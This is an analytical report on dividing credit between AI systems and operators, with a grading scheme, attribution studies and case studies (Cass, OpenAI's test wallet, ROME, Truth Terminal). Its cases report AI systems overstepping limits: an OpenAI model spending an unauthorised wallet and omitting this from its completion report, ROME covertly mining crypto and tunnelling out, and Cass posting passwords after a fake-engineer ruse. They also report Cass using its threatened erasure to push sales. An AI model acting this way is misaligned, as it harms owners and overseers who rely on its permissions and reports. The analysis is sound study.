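# Criteria for apportioning credit between an AI system and its human operators

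## What has to be known before credit can be divided

Apportioning credit for an AI system's work means deciding how much of an achievement belongs to the system and how much to the people around it. The question has become practical because people now often report that an AI earned money, won a following or solved a hard problem by itself. Such reports seldom describe what the operator did. The operator is the person or team that sets up, instructs, supervises or maintains the system during the activity.

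Take an invented headline, "AI earns $10,000 on its own". At least four quite different histories would fit it.

In the first, a woman decides to sell a guide to growing vegetables on balconies and uses a chatbot as her ghostwriter. Over some 300 messages she asks for chapters, throws most of them out and rewrites the rest. She then lays out the book, uploads it to an online shop and advertises it.

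In the second case, a man puts an agent in charge of his T-shirt shop. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser, email or a wallet, to take a series of actions towards a goal. Every morning for thirty days, the agent produces forty designs and the man picks one. The agent then lists it, takes the orders and answers the customers.

In the third history, a trading firm starts 200 agents with the same instruction and the same stake, and does not intervene afterwards. Most lose money. One finishes $10,000 ahead, and the firm announces that one. A run is one attempt by an AI system at a task, from first instruction to final output, so the firm has 200 runs.

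In the fourth case, an operator gives an agent an email address, a payment account and a personality file, which is a standing description of who the agent is and how it should behave (named SOUL.md in the OpenClaw agent software). The operator tells the agent to make money and leaves it alone for a month. The agent finds small programming jobs, delivers the code and collects the fees.

A reporter could defend the headline in each case, though it would be hard to do for the balcony guide. The fourth history is closest to what most readers would imagine, and it requires that no one intervened. An intervention is any human input after the start of a run that changes what the system does or what the public sees of it. Rewriting the personality file in the second week counts as an intervention, but writing it before the run does not. The headline would be the same if an operator had secretly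 typed a hint every evening.

### Five questions and their grades

Five questions separate these histories.

1. Who set the goal? The operator of the programming agent did, by telling it to make money, whereas an agent that began trading when nobody had asked it for income would have set its own.
2. Who chose among the outputs? The T-shirt seller did, each time he picked one design out of forty.
3. Who carried out the actions? The woman uploaded and advertised her book herself, while the programming agent sent its own emails and invoices.
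4. How many attempts lie behind the result? The trading firm made 200 and announced one.
5. What intervention went unreported? The evening hint is an example, if the operator leaves it out of the published account.

The first three questions each get a grade of "human", "shared", "AI" or "unknown". The last two each get a count or "unknown". The grades for the invented histories are below.

| History | Goal | Choice among outputs | Actions | Attempts | Unreported interventions |
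|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcony guide | human | human | human | 1 | about 300 |
| T-shirt shop | human | human | AI | 1 | 30 |
| Trading agents | human | AI | AI | 200 | 0 |
| Programming agent | human | AI | AI | 1 | 0 |
| The headline alone | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Somebody wanted the money in all four histories, so the goal doesn't distinguish them. The trading agents and the programming agent differ only in the number of attempts, but that difference changes what a reader should believe about the system. If one agent in 200 makes a profit, luck is enough to explain it, whereas the same profit from the only agent started is at least some evidence of skill.

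The table includes two kinds of selection. The T-shirt seller performs output selection when he keeps one design and drops thirty-nine, and his taste becomes part of the product. The trading firm performs publication selection when it announces the successful run and leaves out the failures. This makes the system look more reliable than it is but adds nothing to the product.

The first three questions closely parallel those in the debate about authorship. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) ties authorship of AI-assisted work to conception, selection and realisation, and allows that a person may remain the author even when a machine does much of the technical execution. The number of attempts and the unreported interventions concern the evidence more than the authorship, because they affect how far a reader can trust the first three answers.

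Each case in the following sections ends with two or three sentences giving its grades, so that readers can compare cases. The report then covers numbered scales of autonomy and percentage shares, which combine several of these answers into a single figure.

### Autonomy, capability and responsibility

"On its own" describes a system's autonomy, the extent to which it decided and took the steps towards a result without human input. Readers easily mistake this for a claim about capability, which is how well the system performs the task. A system can have a great deal of one and very little of the other. The ghostwriting chatbot may write excellent prose with almost no autonomy, while an agent that runs for a month without human input and loses its stake has a great deal of autonomy but not much capability.

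In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report a series of experiments that varied only how self-directed an AI system was and kept its effectiveness and range of abilities the same. In every version of their story, a person uses an AI system, the system hacks bank accounts, and the account holders lose their savings. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses the means. In the last, the AI also sets the goal, having inferred that wealth would increase its influence. About 160 people each read one version and rated both the user and the AI on scales from 0 to 100.

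When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI (82 versus 62). When the AI chose the method, they rated the AI higher (80 versus 51 for the user). Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. People's intuitions seem to depend strongly on who chose the method and hardly at all on who chose the goal, which is one reason to ask about the goal separately.

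The blame ratings concern responsibility, in the sense of being morally or legally answerable for an outcome. A user who had set neither the goal nor the means still received a blame rating of 49 out of 100, practically the same as the user who had asked for money. People evidently hold users answerable for more than they decided. The same would apply to the operator of the programming agent, who contributed one instruction and deserves little credit for finding the jobs or writing the code. A client who received stolen code would still have a complaint against the operator, and it would be a poor defense to say that the agent acted by itself.

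Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, explain why credit and blame should differ in this way. Blame has a low threshold, since a reckless or negligent person can deserve it without intending the harm or working for it. Credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. A language model removes much of the effort and skill from producing a text, so it lowers the credit its user can earn, but it does not excuse a user who publishes the text without checking it. They expect this to lead to "achievement gaps", in which no human worker can claim much credit for good outcomes, although humans would answer for the bad ones.

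Public opinion fits the argument fairly well. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about a character called Robin, who publishes a blog post after a quick skim. The post is either useful or full of harmful disinformation, and Robin has written it by hand, with a standard language model, or with a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. When Robin used the standard model instead of writing by hand, credit for the useful post fell by about 25 points out of 100 among Americans, 19 among Britons and 12 among Chinese participants. (A programming error invalidated this comparison in Singapore.) Blame for the harmful post did not change significantly in the United States or China, and rose by 11 points in Britain. Credit and blame were measured on separate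 scales, so the sizes of their changes cannot be strictly compared, but credit fell where blame held steady or rose.

With the model fine-tuned on Robin's writing, however, Robin's credit was statistically indistinguishable from the credit for writing by hand, even though Robin did no more work on the day. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2025) found a similar effect for images, where a personalised system raised its user's credit but did not improve opinions of the picture. Participants apparently counted earlier work that had gone into the system. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues go further in *Authorship without writing* (2025), arguing that a researcher who has a language model draft a whole paper can, under certain conditions, have a role like a senior author's. If they are right, the amount a person types is a bad measure of credit, and we have to consider what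 the person decided and contributed beforehand. For an agent, the personality file is an obvious place to look for such contributions.

### The Belamy portrait

People who don't know the answers to the five questions still judge who deserves credit, going by how someone describes the system. The best-known evidence for this comes from an art sale.

On October 25, 2018, Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate of $10,000. The image came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. Christie's promoted the portrait as "not the product of a human mind". *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists the people whom that description leaves out. The Paris art collective Obvious selected, printed,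 marketed and sold the image, and received all the money. Ian Goodfellow had invented GANs, and Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala had developed the version that generated the picture. Robbie Barrat had written code for making Renaissance-style images and put it online, and Obvious appears to have reused it with light changes. Renaissance masters had painted the training images.

Epstein and colleagues simplified the affair into a short story. A crowd uploads photographs, a technologist writes the software, an artist uses it to add a ghost to a scene from the news, and a curator picks one of the images and takes it to auction. Some participants read that the work sold for $400,000, and others read that it broke copyright law and led to a $400,000 fine. All participants rated the responsibility of each party, including the AI, on a seven-point scale, and divided the $400,000 among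 the four human parties.

The first study, with 127 participants after exclusions, looked only for a correlation. Participants also rated how much they thought the AI felt, planned and anticipated things. Those who rated it above the median for these humanlike qualities gave it 4.75 points of responsibility, and the rest gave it 3.03. The first group also gave more to the technologist and the crowd but no more to the artist, so the artist's share of the total was smaller.

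The second study, with 320 participants, tested whether the description causes the shift. Half read about a tool called ImageBrush that executes simple commands from an artist who plans the work. The other half read about SARA, a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from the artist. Describing the system as an agent raised the responsibility people gave to the AI and to the technologist, and lowered the artist's. The technologist's share of the money also rose, and the artist's fell. The curator's and the crowd's shares showed no clear change. The shift did not detectably depend on whether the story ended in a sale or a fine. The order of the humans was the same under both descriptions: artist, curator, technologist, crowd.

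The artist makes the composite ghost in the ImageBrush story, whereas the network makes it in the SARA story. Readers who moved credit accordingly may have been responding sensibly to this difference in who carried out the actions, so the design does not fully support the conclusion that wording alone decides who gets the credit. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of agent-like behaviour from those of humanlike language.

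Later experiments have kept the facts more constant between versions, though neither of the two most relevant ones is a direct replication. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose bad medical advice put people in hospital, and changed little except the grammar. They report that students held the company less responsible when the AI was the subject of the active verbs, and that the AI's share rose only among students with little experience of AI. The evidence is thin because the raw averages hardly differ. The company's average is slightly higher when the AI is the subject (72 against 69 out of 100), and the effect appears only in a regression that takes experience into account. It also conflicts with the portrait study, where the developer's share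 went up.

Epstein repeated his original warning in The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, arguing that humanlike talk about AI takes credit from artists and gives it to the technologists who built the system. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, gives that claim less support than one might expect. The researchers had 718 of their 815 American participants read several pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, in humanlike or neutral wording, and ranked their views on responsibility before and after. The results favoured little or no effect of wording on the responsibility people assigned to users, developers or the AI itself.

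That finding has limits too. The remaining 97 participants read alarming articles about AI risk, as a check on whether a single sitting can change minds at all. The articles changed their views on AI's effect on society and on safety testing but did not clearly change their views on responsibility, so the measure that matters most here may be hard to shift. Participants also judged scenarios unconnected with the articles, whereas those in the portrait study judged the episode they had just read about.

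An occasional humanlike verb probably has little effect on how readers divide credit, but changing who is said to have planned and made the work has a considerably larger one. The phrase "on its own" makes such a change, because it means that nobody chose, acted or stepped in, and readers are usually given no way to check this.

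## Agents that sold mugs and mined cryptocurrency: who set the goal

An agent may seek money because somebody told it to, because it needs money for another task, or for no reason that anyone has identified. Press coverage tends to treat these cases alike, since in each one an AI system does something enterprising that its operator did not specify. Recent examples of the three are, in order, an agent called Cass that tried to sell mugs, a research model at OpenAI that spent a stranger's test currency, and an agent called ROME that mined cryptocurrency during its training.

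### Cass and the mug shop

Hannah Fry, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, built the AI agent Cass in 2026 with the software engineer Brendan Maginnis and presented the results in a video. The team used OpenClaw and gave the agent email, social media, a payment card and about two weeks. They let it pick its own name, and it chose Cassandra, after the prophetess whom nobody believed. The fullest written account is Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026).

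Cass tended to do more than the team asked. Twyman, in *Why AI Agents Are Either the Best or Worst Thing*, quotes its opening prompt from the video as "There is a big pothole in Greenwich." Within seconds Cass had complained to the local council. It then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's real name, which she had not expected. When the team asked for 50 paperclips, Cass found a bargain, failed to get past the anti-bot checks and ran up more than $100 in model fees. Denhard and Wagstaffe, in *Dr Hannah Fry's AI Agent Experiment*, say it was trying to save 50p. They also stress how much professional software skill the people around Cass had to supply.

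The team seems to have had the idea of going into business. According to the blogger tapen's summary of the video in *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, the team asked Cass to start a business. The summary puts Fry at the wrong university, so its wording may not be exact, but such a request fits the rest of the experiment, in which the team gave Cass one task after another. Cass designed the product, a novelty mug printed with a programmer joke, and opened an online shop, and Fry said the team "hadn't told her how to do any of this."

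Afterwards, the team threatened to switch Cass off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor, pitched the Science Museum in London and sent out many messages and posts, but it sold nothing. It told the editor about the deadline and what would happen if it failed.

The mugs did not begin as a plan for survival, although the headline suggests they did. Once the threat was in place, the agent had to make a sale both to meet the team's demand and to stay switched on, so an agent that merely followed orders would have behaved much like one that wanted to go on existing. A test with the same deadline but no threat might have distinguished the two explanations, but the accounts of the experiment do not mention one.

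Another of Fry's tests is slightly relevant here. The team told Cass not to share anything sensitive with an engineer called George, who was really Fry on a second phone. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass then handed over its passwords and posted them on a public website. The prospect of erasure may have outweighed the instruction, or Cass may equally have believed a plausible story from somebody who sounded technical. In both episodes a person brought up the erasure first, but using its predicament as a sales pitch was apparently Cass's own idea.

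The human team set the goal in this case by asking for a business and then for a sale by a fixed hour. Cass carried out the actions, using accounts and a card that people had supplied. It is unknown whether anyone chose among several mug ideas, how many attempts there were, or whether there were any unreported interventions.

### OpenAI's test wallet

On October 15, 2026, OpenAI published a report on an internal research model that had spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. The currency was test ether, which has no market value, on Sepolia, a version of the Ethereum network that developers use for testing. The incident happened during training on June 26, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*.

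People had specified the job in some detail. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes the assignment, which was to update the calculator and database of a crypto trading prototype and to replace placeholder addresses with working contracts on Sepolia. These contracts are programs that run on the network, and installing one costs a fee in the network's tokens. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* notes that the model could install new contracts if it found no suitable existing ones. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) adds that the model was free to devise its own way of completing the task, but had no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any wallet it might discover.

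The model first tried to get free test tokens from developer services and failed. It then wrote a script that checked 362 accounts whose passwords were effectively public, found one with enough tokens and paid the fees from it. In its recorded reasoning, it asked itself whether this was ethical and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and worthless anyway. Its closing message reported the work as complete and left out where the tokens had come from. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that OpenAI discovered the spending only on September 25, in an audit of earlier runs.

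Nobody had asked the model to acquire tokens. It adopted that aim because it could not finish the assignment without paying the fees, and it would presumably have gone no further if the free tokens had arrived. People had set the overall goal, a working prototype. The model chose the method, and in doing so decided that a missing permission did not matter. Carro and Lagnado's participants hardly distinguished an AI that chose only the method from one that also chose the goal, and readers of a headline about a "rogue" agent that "robbed" a wallet may likewise assume that it wanted the money for itself.

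OpenAI has also described this pattern in a model built for long tasks, which tended to take unwanted actions without permission "in pursuit of the user's goal". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees such behaviour as an early form of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different purposes will tend to seek the same useful things, such as money, access and computing power, because these help with almost any task. If that is right, we can tell very little about who set an agent's goal from the fact that it seeks money. An agent working on a trading app needs funds, and one organising a conference might too.

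Humans set the goal here too. The model chose the steps and carried them out, so both are graded "AI". OpenAI's report covers one run. It is unknown how many comparable runs there were in which a model stayed within its permissions, or how many interventions went unreported.

### ROME's unrequested mining

ROME is a language model for agent work, trained by a team linked to the Chinese retail and cloud company Alibaba. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly attempts tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, by running code and using tools. The training software scores each attempt and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

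Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a currency's network. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs, so the researchers compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The researchers then found in the model's logs that the agent had started the steps that produced the traffic. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining and, in one instance, had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer.

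None of the task prompts asked for mining or for the connection, and the tasks required neither. The evidence that ROME carried out the actions is strong, because the firewall's alerts and the training logs agree, but there is much less evidence about what the mining was for. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which leaves their purpose unclear because an instrumental act serves a further aim and a side effect does not. The team's account quotes no reasoning by the agent and does not give the amount mined or the owner of the account that would have received the coins. It also rules out the prompts without discussing the files that the agent was reading. The team had built many of its training tasks from public code repositories, and a file containing mining instructions could explain the incident. When Axios' *This AI agent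 freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to wide attention, neither the researchers nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions.

Later retellings added a motive that the team's account of the incident does not support. Wilkins wrote in *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Starts Mining Crypto to Amass Funds* that the agent had turned to cryptocurrency of its own volition. Oramas (2026) wrote in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* that ROME had apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks.

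By contrast, Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says that ROME did not go rogue or make any conscious decision. It describes the mining as a by-product of reinforcement learning, which led the agent to exploit the network to get a high score. The team also regards the mining as a by-product, but the link to a high score is harder to accept because nobody has shown that mining raised ROME's scores. The article also wrongly places the behaviour outside the training stage, although the alerts came from the training servers.

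The agent may have mined cryptocurrency without any purpose. If the score depended only on whether the agent completed its task, an episode with a correct solution and some pointless mining would score as well as one with the solution alone, so training would do little to discourage the mining. This could explain why the behaviour persisted, but not how it began. Live Science suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about mining, but this is unconfirmed.

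ROME's goal is unknown. If it was trying to obtain the cryptocurrency, the goal would be graded "AI". ROME chose the steps and carried them out. The number of runs that produced the alerts is unstated, and it is unknown whether there were any unreported interventions.

### Four levels of goal-setting

A single answer to "who set the goal?" loses most of what distinguishes these cases. It helps to divide the question into four levels.

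The *final goal* is the outcome that everything else is meant to achieve. One way to find it is to ask what would have made the rest unnecessary. If someone had given OpenAI's model a finished prototype, it would not have needed tokens.

*Intermediate goals* are outcomes an agent pursues because they help it reach its final goal, and it can drop them if it finds another way to get there. Two examples were having enough tokens to pay the fees and having a shop to sell from.

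The *choice of means* covers the particular steps, such as which wallet to use or which journalist to email. The boundary between means and intermediate goals is not sharp, since opening a shop is also a step towards a sale. A workable rule is to call a step an intermediate goal if there were several ways to accomplish it.

*Constraints* are the deadlines, budgets, permissions and prohibitions that limit all this. They need their own level because an operator can contribute a great deal by setting them, without choosing any steps. The security expert Bruce Schneier published a message from an agent that illustrates this (Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*).

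The agent wrote that it had a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to bring the balance to $10. It said it was not allowed to use its operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity checks, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The agent's message is the only source for this, but if it is accurate, a person set the exact goal and the limits, and left the method open within them.

| Level | Cass's mug shop | OpenAI's test wallet | ROME's mining |
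|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal | human | human | unknown |
| Intermediate goals | AI | shared | unknown |
| Choice of means | AI | AI | AI |
| Constraints | human | human, but the model overrode them | human, but the agent overrode them |

The intermediate goals in the OpenAI case are "shared" because people asked for the contracts and the model added the search for tokens. If a case needs a single grade for its goal, that grade should depend on who set the final goal. Any agent that breaks a task into parts sets some intermediate goals, so counting them would give nearly every capable agent partial credit for its goal. Cass, for example, can get credit for the idea of selling mugs but not for the decision to start a business.

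### Goals that come from training

One could object to any attempt to separate an AI system's goals from human ones, because all its goals ultimately come from people. People wrote most of the text that a model learns from, designed the rewards and chose the tasks. On this view, ROME's mining was as much a human product as the prototype that OpenAI's model was told to finish.

The causal claim is largely right, but it cannot help to apportion credit, because by that standard humans set the goals of every system, even one that quietly saves up to pay for its own servers. By the same reasoning, a teacher would have set all the goals of her former pupils. The grade depends on whether a person selected the goal, which implies that they could have named it beforehand. Fry's team could have named the sale, and OpenAI's staff could have named the working prototype. ROME's developers had so little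 idea that it would mine cryptocurrency that they first looked for an intruder.

The objection does show that checking the prompt alone is not enough. If ROME's developers had deliberately rewarded mining, the goal would have come from humans even though no prompt mentioned it. Standing instructions can also supply goals, as the personality file of an agent called MJ Rathbun may have done, and training material might explain the wishes that a chatbot called Truth Terminal stated in public. Grading a final goal as "AI" therefore requires examining the training and the standing instructions as well as the prompt. *Let It Flow* provides only part of that information for ROME.

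Responsibility is a separate matter. The ROME team treated the problem as theirs to fix and built new training data in which the agent encounters security pitfalls and acts safely.

### Vague instructions

The opposite complaint is that an operator who says "make money" has hardly set a goal. The agent still has to find a product, a buyer and a price, and the operator's instruction seems a small contribution by comparison.

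An experiment by Vals AI, reported in TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, shows how much a loose instruction can leave an AI system to decide. Six AI assistants in a simulated world were each asked to get a refund for a cancelled train by January 4 and to try everything possible, whatever it took. The passenger had already missed the deadline for claims. Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in twelve simulated weeks. Grok 4.7 sent 187 in fifteen simulated days, 50 of them to the office of one member of Parliament. Fable 5.1 took details of the passenger's mother's illness from a confidential email and passed them to five organisations. GPT-6 Astra asked free legal clinics for help.

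Each model had only one run, so some of the variation may be chance, and Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised that it was in a test. Still, the differences are too large to attribute to the instruction, which was identical for all six. The assistants differed in their intermediate goals and means, but all of them sought the refund.

"Make money" is vaguer than a request for £350, but the person who gave the instruction can still check the balance and tell whether the agent has succeeded, without asking it what it was trying to do. An instruction to do something worthwhile with a bank account fails this test because the agent must first decide what counts as worthwhile, so the operator and the agent both help set the final goal. If the operator says "do whatever you like", the agent has to set the final goal itself, subject to any goals its training and standing instructions have already given it.

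Cass's pothole is a borderline case. If Fry's prompt was only the sentence Twyman quotes, it stated a fact without requesting anything. Most people would still take it as a request to complain to the council, as Cass evidently did, but few would take it as a request to write to a member of Parliament in Fry's name. "Shared" therefore seems the fairest grade for the pothole goal. The mug shop's goal remains human, because the team could check for a sale at 9 a.m.

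Setting an agent's final goal does not by itself entitle the operator to most of the credit. If an agent told only to "make money" turns a profit, it would be false to report that the AI decided to make money, but the AI may have worked out how to do it.

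## Truth Terminal: who chose among the outputs

In October 2024, several news sites reported that a chatbot called Truth Terminal was, or would soon be, the first AI millionaire. It had done little besides write posts on X, and strangers had sent gifts to its cryptocurrency wallet. But a language model can write many different posts in reply to the same message, and Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, chose which one the public saw.

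### From a shock image to a billion-dollar token

Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, launched a project called Infinite Backrooms in March 2024. In it, two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly. They held 9,000 conversations, according to Blake Dodge's profile of Ayrey in *Slop World*, an issue of Mike Solana's newsletter Pirate Wires. In one, the models invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene image that pranksters had passed around the early web. Walker (2025) reports in *An AI became a crypto millionaire* that Ayrey's goading helped produce one of the religion's texts, so credit was hard to divide even before Truth Terminal existed.

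Ayrey then tried to make an AI version of himself that could talk to Claude in his place. He took Llama 70b, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller body of text, which Agnew puts at 500 megabytes in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Much of the text came from Ayrey's conversations with Claude, which he had used as a diary. A mistake in his code filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. He had hoped for something earnest and curious, but the model wrote crude, attention-seeking jokes and kept returning to goatse. Ayrey had supplied the material for this personality without designing it.

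Truth Terminal first posted on X on June 17, 2024. Three weeks later the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE @truth_terminal", according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. He offered the bot a grant, and it replied with a list of needs, including a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. Ayrey told Walker that Andreessen had first asked him privately whether the bot was truly autonomous and had been satisfied with the answer. Andreessen did not respond to Walker's request for comment. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot had access to the wallet that received the money.

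In the autumn the bot posted repeatedly about "Goatseus Maximus". On October 10, an anonymous user replied to one of its posts with a link to a new token of that name, GOAT for short. GOAT is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, and its price depends almost entirely on attention. Squiffs writes in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that early buyers coaxed the bot into discussing the token, and that the bot then posted that it endorsed it. GOAT's market capitalisation (the price of one token times the number in existence) started at $4,000, soon reached $19 million, and passed $1 billion a month later.

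Holders of GOAT and many other tokens sent some to the bot's wallet, hoping the bot would promote those tokens. In the coverage that followed, Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin* described the endorsement as an "apparently independent choice" that had put the bot on its way to becoming the first AI millionaire. BeInCrypto said the bot ran its account "without human involvement". Squiffs called the account "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence" but mentioned several paragraphs later that it still had human operators.

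Walker gives two figures for the peak value of Truth Terminal's wallet in 2025, about $50 million and more than $66 million. CryptoRank valued it at $43 million, spread over some 500 kinds of token, and pointed out that selling most of them would wreck their prices, so much of this value could not have been turned into cash. Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of Fartcoin, another token inspired by its posts, in a private sale on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly", Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. He also built a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with crypto promoters.

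By October 2025, GOAT's market capitalisation had fallen to about $80 million and the account had nearly 250,000 followers. Ayrey had by then set up the Truth Collective, an organisation he plans to run as a non-profit. The bot legally owns nothing, so the Collective is meant to own the wallets and intellectual property until the law allows AI systems to own property. Human custodians enter into contracts on the bot's behalf.

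### Six jobs and who did them

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the posts | the model |
| Approved them | Ayrey |
| Decided whom the bot met | X users who wrote to it, and Ayrey, who controlled what it read |
| Launched GOAT | an anonymous user |
| Bought GOAT | traders |
| Held the wallet | Ayrey |

The model did only one of these jobs, although the others depended on it. The blog amistrongeryet made much the same point in October 2024, noting that the bot had not created GOAT and that its wealth came from gifts rather than trading. The blog concluded that the story was about crypto culture and had very little to do with AI. That goes slightly too far, since people sent the gifts because they found the model's posts funny. But the headline "AI makes a million dollars" suggests a skill at making money that nobody had observed. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's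 largest holding*, the bot could not even sign a transaction.

Who decided whom the bot met is the hardest question to settle. Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had steered the bot towards Andreessen, because hundreds of people were competing for its attention. But Blockworks's own timeline has Andreessen speaking up first, which is a simpler explanation. Dodge's profile also lists Andreessen among the bot's first few dozen followers, so the two could easily have met without Ayrey's help. But Ayrey did have some control over these encounters. When promoters flooded the account in October, he wrote that he would "need to rethink how mentions work", and he later added the filter.

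The public also chose among the outputs. Truth Terminal often posted dozens of times a day, and the creator of GOAT turned one phrase from those posts into a token. Other traders searched the Infinite Backrooms conversations and found a rambling plan for a token called SCOOP that reserved half the supply for the speaker. They launched SCOOP and sent that half to Truth Terminal's wallet, where it was briefly worth more than $7 million. Nobody would have noticed if the models' many other odd ideas had come to nothing. Much of the talent for inventing tokens lay in the crowd that searched the models' output, though an observer who sees only GOAT and SCOOP could easily attribute it to the AI systems.

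### How Ayrey could steer without writing

On October 20, 2024, Truth Terminal misspelled "groups" as "grouops". Many traders took the typo as proof that a person was secretly writing the posts, and they sold. GOAT's price fell nearly 60 percent, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey replied that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not "inject messaging into its prompting". He said its spelling gets worse the longer it reads X, because it starts to imitate the posts. His explanation is plausible, and a typo is poor evidence of a human author anyway, because language models learn from text full of typos.

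Ayrey mainly contributed by choosing among Truth Terminal's outputs, though the traders were worried that a person was typing them. He told Agnew, "I select branches on this", and described steering his way "down into branches of novelty".

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs from the same starting text therefore tend to produce different continuations, or branches. An operator can ask for eight, read them, keep one and let the model continue from there. That branch becomes part of the model's input, so the choice influences everything that follows. After twenty rounds, the operator has selected one text from an enormous number of possible ones, although the model has written every word of it.

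Ayrey may therefore have told the truth both times. This also fits Walker's account, in which the bot cannot post without Ayrey's input, and Ayrey has it generate more candidates when it comes close to posting something terrible, such as a call to riot. Ayrey did not hide the arrangement. While GOAT was still new, Blockworks reported that the AI wrote the posts and Ayrey approved them.

His claim about prompting is harder to accept. Before the bot endorsed GOAT, he asked it several times whether it endorsed or condemned the token. He may not have regarded a question as a message, but asking one is still an intervention, and his question gave the bot two options while leaving out the option of ignoring the token.

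Ayrey has also described his selection method in two different ways. He told Walker that he tries to pick the answer that best represents the AI's intent, which would favour replies the model gives often. He has elsewhere described steering towards novelty, which favours replies it gives rarely. The account's posts would be a fair sample of the model's output under the first policy, but closer to a selection of highlights under the second, in which case a good part of their wit would be Ayrey's.

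### Counting the choices

By the measure used in information theory, an operator who chooses one of *N* options contributes at most log₂ *N* bits by that choice. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of eight options contributes at most three bits, because three such questions are enough to identify one option, with each answer halving the number that remain.

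For an operator who picks one of eight continuations, twenty times in a row, the ceiling is

20 × log₂ 8 = 20 × 3 = 60 bits.

An operator who chooses one of eight outputs twenty times in a row selects one path among 8²⁰, which is more than a billion billion. The operator can add up to 60 bits of information to the text this way without writing any of it, enough to specify any four words from a list of 32,768.

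An operator who chooses only among finished posts contributes far less for the same effort. Twenty rounds of eight options require reading 160 continuations. Someone who reads 160 complete posts and publishes the best one contributes at most log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits. Branching allows a much larger contribution because each choice builds on the previous one. Ayrey's description of navigating through branches suggests that he worked this way at least some of the time, but he has not said how many rounds a typical post took or how many options he saw in each.

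Picking from *N* independent drafts can make a given kind of post at most *N* times as likely as it would be without selection. If one draft in a hundred praises a certain token, an operator hoping for praise will find some in a batch of eight only about 8 percent of the time. If he asks for more batches, *N* becomes the total number of drafts he has looked through.

An operator's actual contribution will usually fall below the ceiling. An operator who always takes the first option adds nothing, and one who chooses among eight near-copies adds little of interest. At one point in October 2024, Ayrey complained that "100%" of the bot's branches were promoting coins, which would have let him choose the wording but not the subject.

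A count of bits also doesn't measure consequences. Suppose an operator approves 99 of every 100 drafts and blocks one. Each decision carries about 0.08 bits on average, or about 8 bits per hundred drafts. Choosing between two equally good jokes carries a full bit, so ten such choices would outweigh a hundred decisions about what is safe to publish. But if the blocked draft was a call to riot, blocking it mattered more than those ten choices. Ayrey has mentioned "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet", and the account's followers can't know what it was.

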